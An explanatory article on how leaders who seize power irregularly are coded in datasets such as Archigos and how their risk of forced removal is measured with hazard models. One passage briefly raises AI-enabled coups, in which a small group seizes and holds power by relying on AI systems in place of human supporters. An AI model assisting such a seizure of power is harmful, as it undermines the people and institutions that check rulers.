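# Irregular entry into office: how long leaders who seize power last, and whether AI would change it

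## What it means to take power irregularly, and why it matters for how a ruler leaves

Most national leaders take office under their country's rules, by winning an election, inheriting a throne or being chosen by a ruling party. Others break the rules to take office, most often through a coup, in which soldiers or officials overthrow the ruler by force or the threat of it. Political scientists call this an irregular entry, and a leader who comes to power this way can be called a "usurper". Rulers also leave office either by the rules or against them, and how they leave is closely related to what happens to them afterward.

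Many of the numbers on this subject come from Archigos, a dataset of national leaders. According to *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009), it covers 3,025 spells in office across 188 countries between 1875 and 2004, and records when and how each leader took and left office. A later version, available from the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page, runs to the end of 2015 and comes with almost 900 pages of notes on individual cases. The dataset lists the effective leader, meaning whoever exercises power, whatever their formal title. Rafael Trujillo, for example, still counts as leader of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, because he kept running the country while he was not president.

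### Three ways into office

Regular entry means taking office according to the country's prevailing rules and conventions, which need not include an election. When François Duvalier (Papa Doc), the dictator of Haiti, died in 1971, power passed to his son Jean-Claude (Baby Doc), whom he had chosen as his successor. The handover was undemocratic but regular, because it followed the regime's own arrangements.

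Fidel Castro took power in Cuba irregularly in 1959. He gained office because his guerrillas had defeated Fulgencio Batista's forces, not through the rules of the Cuban state. Batista had himself taken power in a coup in 1952. Coups are the most common form of irregular entry, but successful revolts like Castro's also count.

Sometimes another state chooses the ruler. In November 1956 Soviet tanks put down the Hungarian uprising, and Moscow installed János Kádár in place of the prime minister, Imre Nagy. Goemans and his co-authors classify such cases separately as foreign impositions. They count a case only if the other state acts directly, not if it merely encourages a local plotter.

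About 80% of the entries in Archigos are regular and 18%, or 549 over 130 years, are irregular. Foreign powers imposed only 41 leaders. *Cursus Honorum* (Baturo 2016), a separate dataset on the careers of 1,501 leaders between 1960 and 2010, has similar proportions with finer categories: 12% came in by coup, 2.5% by civil war or revolt, and 1% were installed by a foreign power.

### Coups, autocoups and the people behind a ruler

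A coup changes who rules, whereas in an autocoup (or self-coup) a leader already in office unlawfully extends his or her power. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992, when he shut down Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's backing. Because he was already in office, a list of how leaders took office will still record him as having won an election. Such a list can therefore mislead anyone using it to judge how a ruler holds power.

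Coups and autocoups can leave a country in much the same position, because a junta that sets the constitution aside removes the term limit just as a president who abolishes it does. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) treats the two as "two sides of the same coin". It counts eight African countries where military coups have suspended or disrupted the constitution since 2015, and reports that the soldiers have shown no commitment to giving up power in any of them. But evading a term limit is not always an autocoup. A president who removes the limit through the constitution's own amendment procedure may have broken no law, in which case the term doesn't strictly apply, even if the result is similar.

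The officers, officials and other elites whose support keeps a ruler in power make up the ruling coalition, which can outlast the ruler. Baby Doc inherited his father's coalition. Plutarco Calles of Mexico finished his term as president in 1928, then founded a party to stop the country's factions from fighting over power. His influence in the party let him dominate the government until 1934. In the Iranian revolution of 1979, by contrast, the people who had ruled with the Shah fell with him. A change of leader is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the coalition changed as well.

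### What happens to leaders afterwards

Goemans and his co-authors recorded the worst thing that happened to each of 2,573 leaders in the year after they lost power. They stopped at a year so that any punishment would more likely reflect what the leader did in office than what he or she did afterward. Refuge in a foreign embassy counts as exile, and house arrest counts as prison.

| How the leader left | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Killed |
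| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Illness or natural death | 41 | 90% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Irregular, by domestic opponents | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Deposed by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |
| All | 2,573 | 75% | 15% | 6% | 5% |

Of the 1,893 leaders who left office by the rules, 93% went unpunished and three lost their lives. Of the 567 who lost office irregularly, 19% went unpunished, 43% went into exile, 18% went to prison and 20% (114 leaders) lost their lives.

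Part of this is true by definition, because an assassination counts as an irregular removal. For some of those 114, the killing was the removal rather than something that followed it. Even with everyone who died left out of both groups, 76% of the leaders who fell irregularly ended up in exile or prison, against 7% of those who left by the rules.

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, ran a similar count on leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003 and got nearly the same result: 92% of regular departures and 20% of irregular ones brought no punishment. Both counts come from the same research effort and cover many of the same people, so Goemans's figures add little independent confirmation.

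According to Goemans, a coup leader usually wants the job, and a deposed leader who is alive, free and at home can rally supporters and take it back. Exile, prison and execution all make that harder. Losing an election doesn't create the same problem, because the winner can govern while the loser stays free and at home. Wim Kok resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's part in failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, and went on to well-paid seats on company boards.

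In Haiti, by contrast, eight presidents fell between December 1908 and July 1915. Four went into exile, one went to prison, one died in an explosion and one faced execution. A mob dragged the last of them out of the French legation and tore him to pieces. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza suggest that people still sought the presidency because it was a way to get very rich. They also suggest that staying out of power may have been no safer, since whoever held the office could persecute a rival.

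These figures don't prove that the way leaders leave office causes what happens to them afterwards. The table doesn't adjust for differences between countries, and some countries punish former rulers however they leave. Causation could also run the other way, since leaders who expect prison may refuse to step down until someone forces them out. Still, leaders deposed by another state escaped punishment about as rarely as those ousted by coups and revolts, though only one of the 72 died. This suggests that forcible removal brings punishment whoever carries it out, but that domestic opponents do most of the killing.

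Rulers can see all this as well as any political scientist can, and it affects what they do while still in office. In 1978 Idi Amin, who had taken power in Uganda in a coup seven years before, faced a collapsing economy and unrest in the army that kept him there. He began to purge his inner circle, including his vice-president, General Mustafa Adrisi, who then had a highly suspicious car accident. Regiments loyal to Adrisi revolted, the survivors fled into Tanzania, and Amin sent troops after them. Goemans follows contemporaries who took the invasion to be mainly a way of dealing with Amin's own soldiers. (It went badly: Tanzanian forces drove Amin out of the country the next year.)

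Goemans found that defeat in a war or an international crisis raised a leader's risk of irregular removal but had no clear effect on the risk of leaving by regular means. When Goemans combined all departures, defeat in a crisis appeared to make no significant difference. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of a ruler's security based only on how long the ruler will last.

### How researchers came to count leaders

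Nobody assembled these figures much earlier, probably because political scientists had largely stopped studying individual leaders. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2020), in *Studying Leaders and Elites*, explain that the field once took it for granted that leaders mattered. Scholars of international relations, influenced by Kenneth Waltz, then turned to the structure of the international system, while scholars of domestic politics turned to institutions and strategy. Some scholars came to regard explanations based on a particular leader as unscientific, and the subject came back into favour only in the last two decades or so.

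The data that suited this outlook described countries, and they missed many irregular changes of leader. Polity, a widely used index, scores states from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy, and Castro's revolution moved Cuba only from −9 to −7. Goemans and his co-authors found 245 country-years in Archigos in which one leader fell irregularly and another entered irregularly within twelve months. Polity had 190 country-years with a transition to or from democracy, and only 15 country-years appeared in both sets.

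A few scholars had kept studying political leaders. Jean Blondel, who had already published a book on postwar heads of government, tried to give the field a general framework. In *Political leadership* (1987), he sorted the world's leaders by their goals and by the constraints and opportunities around them, so that others could compare them systematically. The book was mainly a plan for research, and in Baturo's view it introduced no new data.

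In *Time and Power in Africa* (1989), Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle applied life tables, which actuaries use to estimate how long people will live, to African rulers' time in power. They found that the risk of losing power fell the longer a leader had held it, and that time already served predicted survival better than anything else they knew about the leader or the country. Their 1991 book, *Of Time and Power*, extended the work to 167 countries.

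Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza complained that some of the earlier data had two or more people ruling the same country at once, and that there were significant gaps in the sequence of leaders. These are serious faults for anyone studying how rulers fall, because an overlap makes it unclear when the first leader lost power, and a gap makes it unclear who replaced whom. The three researchers also complained that the older sources held very little about individual leaders beyond the dates they entered and left office. That is a bit unfair to Bienen and van de Walle, whose book did include how leaders entered and left office, their age, and whether they were soldiers or civilians, according to the list of variables on the economics blog devecondata (2007). But the book's data stop in 1987. Chiozza and Goemans (2011), in *Data and measurement*, blame the lack of systematic data for much of the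 neglect of leaders in research on war, and they say they built Archigos with Gleditsch to provide such data for a book of their own.

### Two questions about usurpers

A list that records how leaders both enter and leave office lets researchers ask whether the two are connected. Goemans and his co-authors estimate that usurpers face over three times the risk of irregular removal that rulers who came in by the rules do. That figure depends on who counts as a usurper, what is compared, and whether seizing power makes a ruler vulnerable or mostly happens in countries where every ruler is vulnerable.

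The other, newer question is whether a ruler who relied on AI would be any safer than earlier usurpers or would only face different enemies. The people best placed to topple a ruler tend to be the ones the ruler can't do without, such as the officers who command the troops and the officials who run the state. Advanced AI might do some of their work. That could make possible an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by relying on AI systems where earlier plotters needed human supporters. The new ruler might then go on governing with far fewer people close enough to be dangerous.

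## How to record the way a leader came to power

The estimate that usurpers face over three times the usual risk of irregular removal comes from a dataset that codes how each ruler came to power. Most rulers are easy to code; Angela Merkel, for example, clearly became chancellor of Germany by regular means. The hard cases tend to involve coups, juntas and assassinations, so coding mistakes mostly affect the rulers whose risk the analyst wants to estimate.

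A coder has to determine first who actually rules the country, then when that person came to power, and then how. The order matters because the choice of leader or date can change how the entry is coded.

### Who is really in charge

In Archigos, Goemans and colleagues first identify a country's leader by its type of government. They record the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one, and generally the party chairman in a communist state. In countries that mix parliamentary and presidential systems, such as Finland, France and Portugal, they record the president, because presidents there typically control foreign policy. If someone else holds the real power, as Trujillo did, they record that person instead.

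Recording leaders by title alone would produce some misleading records. Deng Xiaoping ran China from 1978 to 1989 without ever heading the Communist Party. Vladimir Putin remained Russia's effective leader between 2008 and 2012, when he was prime minister and Dmitry Medvedev was president. A coder who followed the presidency would give Putin a regular exit in 2008 and a new entry in 2012, splitting one long period in power into two shorter ones. The errors would be worse for Panama, where General Manuel Noriega ran the country as its military commander in the 1980s while civilians held the presidency. Noriega would be missing from the list, and each president he pushed out would count as a ruler who had lost power.

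Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, combined several older datasets into a list of 773 rulers of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. Their sources sometimes disagreed about who was in charge, because some listed the nominal head of government and others the effective leader. They settled the disagreements by researching each case.

*Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for identifying the leader when power is split. It applies to the Leader Survival Data, the post-1789 part of the larger dataset Political Leaders through Time. If different people control different policies, the leader is whoever decides foreign policy. If they control different regions, the leader is whoever has the most influence over areas with about half the population or more. If nobody meets that test, the leader is whoever has the most influence in the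 capital. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but two coders working on the same civil war should at least reach the same answer.

### When the spell began

A ruler's spell begins when he or she takes effective control, which may be well before an inauguration. In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet led the junta that overthrew President Salvador Allende on September 11, 1973, but did not name himself president until June 1974, according to the Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity index. His spell should start in September 1973, because starting it when he became president would leave out nine months of his rule.

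Those nine months matter more than a later nine months would. In preliminary work, Goemans and colleagues found that the effect of an irregular entry is typically strong at first and then fades, and they advise researchers to account for the time since entry as well as the type of entry. Dating spells from the formal title also drops every usurper who fell before getting one, which would make usurpers look safer than they are.

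Very short spells cause a related problem. The median spell in Archigos lasts 729 days, and the mean is about twice that because a few rulers stay for decades. The shortest 5% last less than three weeks, and some last less than a day. Sudduth and Bell leave out anyone who held power for less than a week. This makes sense for studying people who actually governed, but it removes some of the clearest examples of a usurper in danger, such as officers who seized power and lost it within days.

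### Regular, irregular or imposed

After establishing the ruler and the date, the coder classifies the entry as regular, irregular or a foreign imposition. Archigos counts an entry as regular if it was made "according to the prevailing rules, provisions, conventions and norms of the country". Of the 3,025 entries in the 2009 version, 2,433 were regular, 549 were irregular, 41 were foreign impositions and 2 were unknown. Version 4.1, from the University of Rochester, has 3,409 records.

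The categories look simple, but the rules behind them have two consequences that often surprise people.

A designated successor's entry counts as regular even if the previous ruler left office irregularly. If assassins kill a president and the vice-president takes over, the president's exit is irregular but the vice-president's entry is regular. An interim leader whom the legislature appoints under the country's rules also enters regularly. Goemans and colleagues wanted to identify changes in the ruling coalition, which they do by looking for an irregular exit followed by an irregular entry. A vice-president who takes over under the constitution usually doesn't change the coalition.

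Indirect foreign backing doesn't make an entry an imposition, and the same rule applies to removals. For example, Goemans and colleagues classify the removals of Allende and Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister who fell in 1953, as irregular and carried out by domestic forces, even though people widely believe, or know, that another country was behind each coup.

Sudduth and Bell classify Mossadegh's fall as a foreign overthrow, like the American removal of Mullah Omar in Afghanistan in 2001. A study of how often domestic opponents topple rulers would include the 1953 coup if it used Archigos, but not if it used Sudduth and Bell's data. For entries, how such cases are classified matters mainly to studies of imposed rulers. Moving ten cases between the irregular and imposed groups would change the size of the irregular group by about 2% and the imposed group by about a quarter.

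Archigos is the obvious dataset for comparing usurpers with other leaders, because it covers both democracies and dictatorships and goes back to 1875. But it has only one code for irregular entry, so Castro, whose guerrillas destroyed the old regime, gets the same code as a general who replaces another general and changes nothing else. It records exits in much more detail. For leaders who fell irregularly after 1918, it distinguishes between removal by protesters, rebels and soldiers, and records whether they had foreign support. The University of Rochester's page on the dataset still lists finer entry codes among the plans for future versions.

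### Eight ways to become a dictator

Sudduth and Bell's scheme fills this gap for non-democratic governments. They sorted the 773 rulers into eight types of entry.

| Type of entry | Leaders | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular selection or election | 259 (33.5%) | A handover with a precedent, such as an heir's succession or a party's usual choice |
| First selection or election | 172 (22.3%) | A peaceful handover without a precedent, such as a founder's first transfer to an heir |
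| Forced selection or election | 88 (11.4%) | The outgoing government chooses a new leader in a crisis |
| Reshuffling coup | 95 (12.3%) | A coup that puts a new person at the head of the existing regime |
| Regime-changing coup | 108 (14.0%) | A coup after which the new leader immediately and significantly changes the institutions |
| Successful rebellion | 27 (3.5%) | Rebels defeat the government and their leader takes over |
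| Successful protest | 4 (0.5%) | Protesters bring down the government and their leader takes over |
| Foreign installation | 20 (2.6%) | Another government is the main armed force that selects the leader |

They then combined the types into broader groups. Regime-changing coups, rebellions and protests make up "irregular regime replacement", with 139 leaders. Reshuffling coups and forced selections make up "irregular regime reorganization", with 183. This grouping fits their argument that a usurper who has overthrown a whole regime has shown strength that other rulers haven't. Readers who doubt the argument can regroup the eight types.

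The distinction between regime-changing and reshuffling coups comes from the political scientists Aksoy, Carter and Wright. It depends on whether the new leader changes institutions "significantly and immediately", and both words leave room for judgement. A general who dissolves parliament on the first day has clearly carried out a regime-changing coup. If he waits eighteen months, until he feels secure, then under this wording he came in by a reshuffling coup and later carried out an autocoup.

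First selections are a bigger problem. Sudduth and Bell count these 172 leaders as regular entries, but their definition of irregular reorganization includes peaceful entries "where there are no established rules/norms", and gives unestablished succession as an example. Raúl Castro, who took over from his brother Fidel in a handover with no precedent, is in the regular group, but someone applying the written definition to a similar new case could reasonably code it as irregular. This affects more than a fifth of the leaders, so an analyst should decide how to treat first selections before looking at any results.

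The scheme leaves out democratic governments by design, so it is a poor guide to how dictators compare with elected rulers. The omission also distorts some of the counts. Protest movements forced out 31 of the rulers but brought only four to power as dictators, and Sudduth and Bell explain that leaders who enter after successful protests often democratise. Four cases are too few to support conclusions about protest leaders as a group.

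### Who made the choice

The Leader Survival Data are organised around another question: who put the leader in office? The codebook offers eleven answers:

- force or the threat of it, as in a coup or rebellion
- a foreign power
- the ruling party in a one-party state
- a royal council
- hereditary succession
- the military
- the legislature
- the head of state
- the head of government
- a direct popular election
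- some other body

Coders record every body that took part, and then the one that had the most critical influence.

This makes the data useful for studying who put a ruler in power. They distinguish a ruler the party chose from one the army chose, while Archigos might code both as regular. But coups and rebellions share a single code, so the data can't distinguish Castro from Pinochet.

Chatterton and colleagues also let coders mark an answer as highly uncertain. This is a good idea for anyone coding by hand, because an analyst can then run an estimate with and without the doubtful cases and see whether the result depends on them.

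The data include kings and presidents who hold the title but don't govern, as well as the people who do, and a separate code distinguishes the two. An analyst who doesn't filter on that code will have several rulers of the same country at the same time, which is one of the faults that led Goemans and his co-authors to build Archigos.

### Hard cases

Pinochet's entry is fairly easy to classify, and only its date is easy to get wrong. Under the Archigos rules it is irregular, and American hostility to Allende doesn't make it a foreign imposition. It is a regime-changing coup by Sudduth and Bell's definition, since the junta dissolved Congress and took over legislative as well as executive power.

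**Hosni Mubarak, Egypt, 1981.** Soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat in October, and Mubarak, the vice-president, succeeded him. This looks like a regular entry under the Archigos rule, but Sudduth and Bell call it a forced selection, which puts Mubarak among the irregular entrants. Both codes are defensible because Mubarak came in under the existing rules and inherited Sadat's coalition, but did so in a crisis and without having shown he could win a fight for power.

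Counting crisis successors, such as Mubarak, as regular or irregular entrants can change an estimate substantially, in either direction. In an invented dataset of 1,000 dictators, 90 of the 300 irregular entrants (30%) later fell irregularly, as did 70 of the 700 regular entrants (10%), a ratio of three to one. If 60 of the regular entrants were crisis successors, and 24 of those 60 fell irregularly, counting them as irregular entrants would change the rates to 32% (114 of 360) and 7% (46 of 640) and raise the ratio to 4.4. If only three of the 60 had fallen irregularly, the same change would cut the ratio to about 2.5. In Sudduth and Bell's real data, reclassifying all 88 forced selections as regular would reduce the share of leaders with some kind of irregular or foreign entry from 44% to 33%.

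**Olusegun Obasanjo, Nigeria, 1976.** Plotters killed the head of the military government, General Murtala Muhammed, but their coup failed, and the surviving junta chose Obasanjo to replace him. Sudduth and Bell code this as a forced selection too. Taking entry codes from a list of coups can miss cases like this. The coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), for example, lists successful and failed attempts separately, so an analyst who checked only the successes could conclude that nothing unusual had happened in Nigeria that year.

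**A junta with no clear head.** After Argentina's coup of 1976, the commanders of the army, navy and air force held supreme power together and chose General Jorge Videla as its first president. General Roberto Viola succeeded him in March 1981, on the junta's timetable. General Leopoldo Galtieri replaced Viola that December, officially because of Viola's health. If the president is the effective leader, Videla's entry is irregular and Viola's is regular. Galtieri's depends on whether the medical explanation is true. Sudduth and Bell accept such explanations unless there is very strong evidence that they were a pretext, and many people think this one was.

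If the junta is the ruler, no leader lost office in 1981. The Leader Survival Data allow for this with a code for collective bodies, whereas Archigos requires an individual. The choice affects how many removals are recorded in which fellow officers oust the leader but keep the regime, a kind of removal that matters a great deal for usurpers. Archigos has 32 such removals through internal power struggles, and a coder who treated juntas as single rulers would miss many of them.

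**A coup leader who later wins an election.** Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana by coup on 31 December 1981, won a presidential election in 1992 and stepped down in January 2001 after two elected terms. He held power continuously, so he has one spell with an irregular entry and a regular exit. His entry still counts as irregular because the election changed his legal position but not how he first took power.

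In the Leader Survival Data, though, a leader gets a new row whenever the type of office changes. Rawlings could therefore appear first as a ruler who came in by force and then as one who came in by popular vote. This works for studying offices but can mislead a study of leaders who seized power. If soldiers had overthrown him in 1999, his removal would have counted as that of an elected president, not of someone who took power by coup in 1981. Before estimating anything, an analyst should join consecutive rows for the same person and keep the earliest entry code.

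General Antonio Kébreau headed a military council in Haiti for four months in 1957, until François Duvalier took office. Sudduth and Bell count him among 93 interim placeholders, 12% of their list, and exclude them all from their analysis. They report that including the placeholders raises the estimated chance of voluntary resignation and lowers that of every kind of irregular removal, but that their main findings hold.

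There is a good case for excluding leaders who were never trying to keep power, but coders usually know what each leader went on to do. If two generals promise to leave after elections, and one does while the other stays for ten years, the first looks like a placeholder and the second like a dictator. Excluding only the first removes a usurper because he left peacefully, which makes seizing power look more dangerous. It would be better to decide from what people could see at the time, such as a legal limit on the interim leader's term.

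### Why an autocoup leaves the code alone

Fujimori entered office regularly in July 1990, and his autocoup of April 1992 did not change how his entry is coded, because an entry code covers only how a leader first came to power. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a count by Zhu of 106 attempted autocoups between 1945 and 2020, of which 86 succeeded. A search for irregular entries will miss these autocoups unless the leader also entered irregularly.

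The regular group in any of these datasets therefore includes some leaders who rule much as usurpers do after staging an autocoup. Including them could make the gap between the groups look too big or too small, depending on how secure they are in office. The same work finds that they last about twice as long on average after the autocoup as coup leaders do after their coup.

It is better to leave Fujimori's entry as regular and record the date of his autocoup in a separate column. The analyst can then count him as an ordinary elected president up to that date and as something else afterwards. Changing his entry to irregular would create a new error. He had to stay in office from July 1990 to April 1992 to carry out the autocoup, so counting him as a usurper from the start would add 21 months to the usurpers' total time in office during which he could not have fallen. If he had fallen then,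 he would never have joined their group.

The Leader Survival Data come closer than Archigos to recording this, because they distinguish a president with a fixed term from a head of state who rules for life with no constitutional means of removal. François Duvalier, who won an election in 1957 and became president for life in 1964, should therefore get a second row. Fujimori probably should not, because he kept the title and a fixed term. But the codebook is inconsistent about how the first row ends. It has a code for moving to a new type of office by irregular procedures, which seems intended for such cases, but according to a note, coders should enter "other regular exit" whenever a change of office requires a new row. Following the note would mean recording a regular exit for Duvalier in 1964, seven years before he died in power.

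### Putting datasets together

Most analysts will need more than one dataset, and some of the worst errors come from joining them. The name of the country column in the raw Archigos file suggests that it uses the codes of the Correlates of War project, a widely used source on wars and states. It actually uses Gleditsch and Ward's codes, which differ for some countries, so a careless merge can attach one country's rulers to another country's economy. Matching by leaders' names is also unreliable, because the version of Archigos in peacesciencer, a package for the statistics program R, leaves the accents off some of them. But it is hard to avoid with the Leader Survival Data, which don't yet have a unique number for each leader.

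The version 4.1 data run to the end of 2015, but the case descriptions stop at the start of that year, so a leader who took power in 2015 may have a code with no published explanation. Leaders who took power after 2015 need to be coded by hand, preferably with a sentence or two explaining each decision.

Agreement between datasets is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chatterton and colleagues take their dates mainly from Worldstatesmen, an online list of rulers that was also one of the principal sources for Archigos, and their exit rules from the Archigos codebook. If both datasets give the same date for a coup, they may have taken it from the same website, so for an obscure ruler a newspaper from the time is a useful check.

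## How to measure the risk that a leader is removed by force

The simplest way to measure the risk is to count the leaders removed by force. Goemans and colleagues present their threefold figure as a descriptive pattern and don't give the counts behind it. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, by Zhu Qi, a political scientist at the University of Essex, gives counts based on Archigos data for 1945 to 2015.

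| How the leader entered | Leaders | Later lost office irregularly | Share | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregularly | 308 | 158 | 51.3% | 1.05 |
| By the rules | 1,472 | 213 | 14.5% | 0.17 |

Dividing 51.3% by 14.5% gives a risk ratio of about 3.5. If chance were the only source of error, the true ratio would probably lie between 3.0 and 4.2. Zhu's counts and the threefold figure come from the same dataset, so the counts show where that figure comes from but don't independently confirm it.

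Some studies would report the same counts as an odds ratio of 6.2. Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. For usurpers that is 158 divided by 150, or 1.05, and for the other leaders it is 213 divided by 1,259, or 0.17. The odds ratio is almost equal to the ratio of probabilities when an event is rare, but the two differ more as the event becomes common, and irregular removal is common among usurpers. Someone who read 6.2 as "six times as likely" would conclude that about 90% of usurpers are removed irregularly, when the real share is 51%.

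An analyst who tracked only usurpers would miss most irregular removals. Of the 371 in the table, 213 (57%) were of leaders who had entered office by the rules, because there are far more of them than usurpers.

### What the raw comparison leaves out

The 1,472 regular entrants include every prime minister of Denmark and New Zealand since 1945, and nobody has overthrown either country's government in that time. They also include dictators who inherited power or rose through a ruling party, but usurpers mostly rule countries where coups happen. The ratio of 3.5 therefore partly reflects differences between countries, and it would be well above one even if seizing power made no difference to a ruler's safety.

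Some of the leaders were also still in office when the data stopped at the end of 2015. Omar al-Bashir, who took power in Sudan by coup in 1989, therefore counts as one of the 150 usurpers who did not fall irregularly, although soldiers overthrew him in April 2019. Robert Mugabe, who became Zimbabwe's leader by winning an election in 1980, counts among the regular entrants who did not fall irregularly, but the army forced him out in November 2017.

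The third problem is that the share of leaders who ever fell irregularly depends on how long each leader stayed in office. Suppose two presidents each have a 3% chance of falling to a coup in any given year. If one retires after four years and the other stays for twenty, their chances of ever being overthrown are 11% and 46%. A table of shares would make the second look about four times as exposed, although both faced the same risk in each year they held office.

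### From lifetime shares to yearly risk

Researchers handle both the unfinished spells and the differences in time by estimating a hazard, the chance that a leader in office at the start of a period loses office during it. The invented figures below follow 100 leaders who seized power.

| Year in power (invented) | In office at the start | Fell by force | Left by the rules | Records stop | Hazard of falling by force |
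| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 20% |
| 2 | 60 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 15% |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5% |

The "records stop" column is for rulers like Bashir. Fifteen of the 100 took power so recently that their records cover only one year. They count in the first year's calculation, because they were in office and could have fallen, but not in later years. Statisticians call these spells censored. Treating the fifteen as permanent survivors would make usurpers look too safe, while leaving them out altogether would discard a year of evidence about each of them.

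Multiplying the yearly chances of not falling gives the survival curve. In the example, 80% of leaders get through the first year without a forced removal, 80% × 85% = 68% get through two years, and 68% × 95% = 65% get through three. The chance of a forced fall within three years is therefore about 35%, whereas dividing the 31 leaders who fell by the original 100 would give 31%.

Average tenure is a poor substitute for the survival curve, because the average can't be calculated until the last ruler has left office. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive. *Duration models*, an online methods text, explains that they often report the median instead, because they only have to wait until half the patients have died. The median is the time at which the survival curve crosses 50%. In the invented example, the curve is still above 50% after three years.

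### Putting two groups side by side

Suppose leaders who entered by the rules have hazards of 4%, 5% and 5% in their first three years. Dividing the usurpers' hazards of 20%, 15% and 5% by these gives hazard ratios of 5, 3 and 1.

Real data are messier, with countries that differ in wealth, population and type of government, and most researchers use the Cox model to compare like with like. In its simplest form it is

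hazard(t) = baseline hazard(t) × e^(βx)

where t is the time since the leader took office, and x is 1 for a usurper and 0 for anyone else. The hazard ratio is e^β. Other factors, such as income per head, each get their own x and β, and each multiplies the hazard.

To estimate β, the software compares each ruler who is removed with everyone else who was still in office after the same length of time. If usurpers make up a tenth of these comparison groups but a third of the rulers who fall, the estimate of β will be positive. The analyst doesn't have to specify how dangerous the first month is compared with the tenth year, because each comparison is between rulers who have been in office equally long.

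The Cox model does assume that the hazard ratio stays constant over time, called the proportional hazards assumption. The invented usurpers violate it, because their hazard ratio falls from five in the first year to three in the second and one in the third. A Cox model would summarise these as a single ratio of about three, which would be right for the second year, much too low for the first and much too high for the third. A standard check using Schoenfeld residuals tests whether a factor matters more among early removals than among late ones. It needs a fair number of removals to detect a change, so a small study can pass it even if its hazard ratio does change over time.

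A hazard ratio of three also doesn't mean that three times as many usurpers will eventually fall. If the yearly hazards are 3% and 9%, the chances of forced removal within twenty years are 46% and 85%, so the second is less than twice the first. Zhu's 3.5 and a hazard ratio from another study are different quantities, even if both are described as "three times the risk".

### Several ways to lose office

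A ruler can lose an election, retire, die, or fall to a coup, and only whichever happens first appears in the data. Researchers call these competing risks and usually estimate a separate Cox model for each way of leaving office. In the model of forced removals, a president who retires after six years counts as having survived six years without being removed by force, and then leaves the data.

Goemans studied 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, with a record for each calendar year a leader was in power. Of these leaders, 1,319 left by the rules and 477 lost power irregularly. He estimated one model for regular exits, one for irregular exits, and a third that combined all exits, which had been the usual practice.

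The combined model is misleading about democracies because it counts regular and irregular exits together. Prime ministers in parliamentary democracies mostly leave by the rules. Their hazard of losing office is nearly four times an autocrat's, but their hazard of irregular removal is about half an autocrat's, so expected tenure is a poor guide to their security. Having held office before also affects the two kinds of exit differently. Returning leaders are less likely to leave by the rules and, on weaker evidence, more likely to be removed irregularly.

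Goemans also gave each country its own multiplier, known as a frailty term, to allow for dangers that the measured factors miss. The estimates imply that in a country one standard deviation above the norm, a leader's hazard of irregular removal is about 50% higher than the country's income, type of government and other measured factors would predict. This only partly answers the objection that usurpers just live in dangerous countries, because the method assumes that a country's multiplier is unrelated to how its leaders come to power. According to figures in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, Bolivia had 23 coup attempts between 1950 and 2023, 11 of which succeeded. In a country like that, coups both install and remove rulers, so the estimate for usurpers will include some of the country's own danger.

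Treating the exits separately also requires assuming that the risks are independent, meaning that leaders who left by the rules would have been no more or less likely to face a coup, had they stayed, than similar leaders who did stay. This could easily be false. For example, a general who hears that his colonels are plotting might call an election and step down. He would count as a regular exit, and because rulers like him leave just before a coup, the estimated hazard of irregular removal would be too low.

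Nobody can check this assumption directly, since nobody knows when a ruler who retired would otherwise have fallen. In the online appendices to *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans use two indirect tests of whether the estimates for one kind of exit change much when another kind is left out. They conclude that the assumption holds in all but a handful of cases. That conclusion is generous, because on one of the tests, the Small–Hsiao test, 25 of the 64 results they list go against the assumption, including all four for democracies and all ten for rich countries.

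Still, it passes both tests for all leaders taken together, the sample that matters most here. Many of the 64 results also come from repeating the tests on slightly different copies of the same data. Irregular removals are rare in rich democracies, so the tests have very few cases to use there, and Chiozza and Goemans warn that such tests can contradict each other. I would treat the estimates for poorer and less democratic countries as reasonable and those for rich democracies as rough.

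Goemans's 2008 study grouped removals by domestic opponents with removals by foreign armies, because separating them failed the Small–Hsiao test. A few of its "irregular" removals were therefore carried out by foreign armies.

### How quickly the extra risk fades

Goemans's 2008 model shows how quickly the effect of an irregular entry fades. He found that manner of entry failed the proportional hazards check, so he let its effect change with the logarithm of time in office. From the survival probabilities he reports, these are the chances that a leader who stays out of international conflict will fall irregularly, within one year and within five:

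| Type of government | Entered by the rules, 1 year | Entered irregularly, 1 year | Entered by the rules, 5 years | Entered irregularly, 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocracy | 2.6% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| Mixed regime | 4.5% | 14.8% | 22.8% | 33.2% |
| Parliamentary democracy | 1.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Presidential democracy | 1.6% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Transitional regime | 4.9% | 16.3% | 24.9% | 36.1% |

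(Mixed regimes combine democratic and autocratic features, and transitional ones are in the middle of changing from one system to another.)

Usurpers are more than three times as likely to fall irregularly in the first year as leaders who came in by the rules under the same type of government, and about one and a half times as likely over five years. The type of government matters at least as much. Among leaders who came in by the rules, dictators are 2.6 times as likely as prime ministers to fall irregularly over five years.

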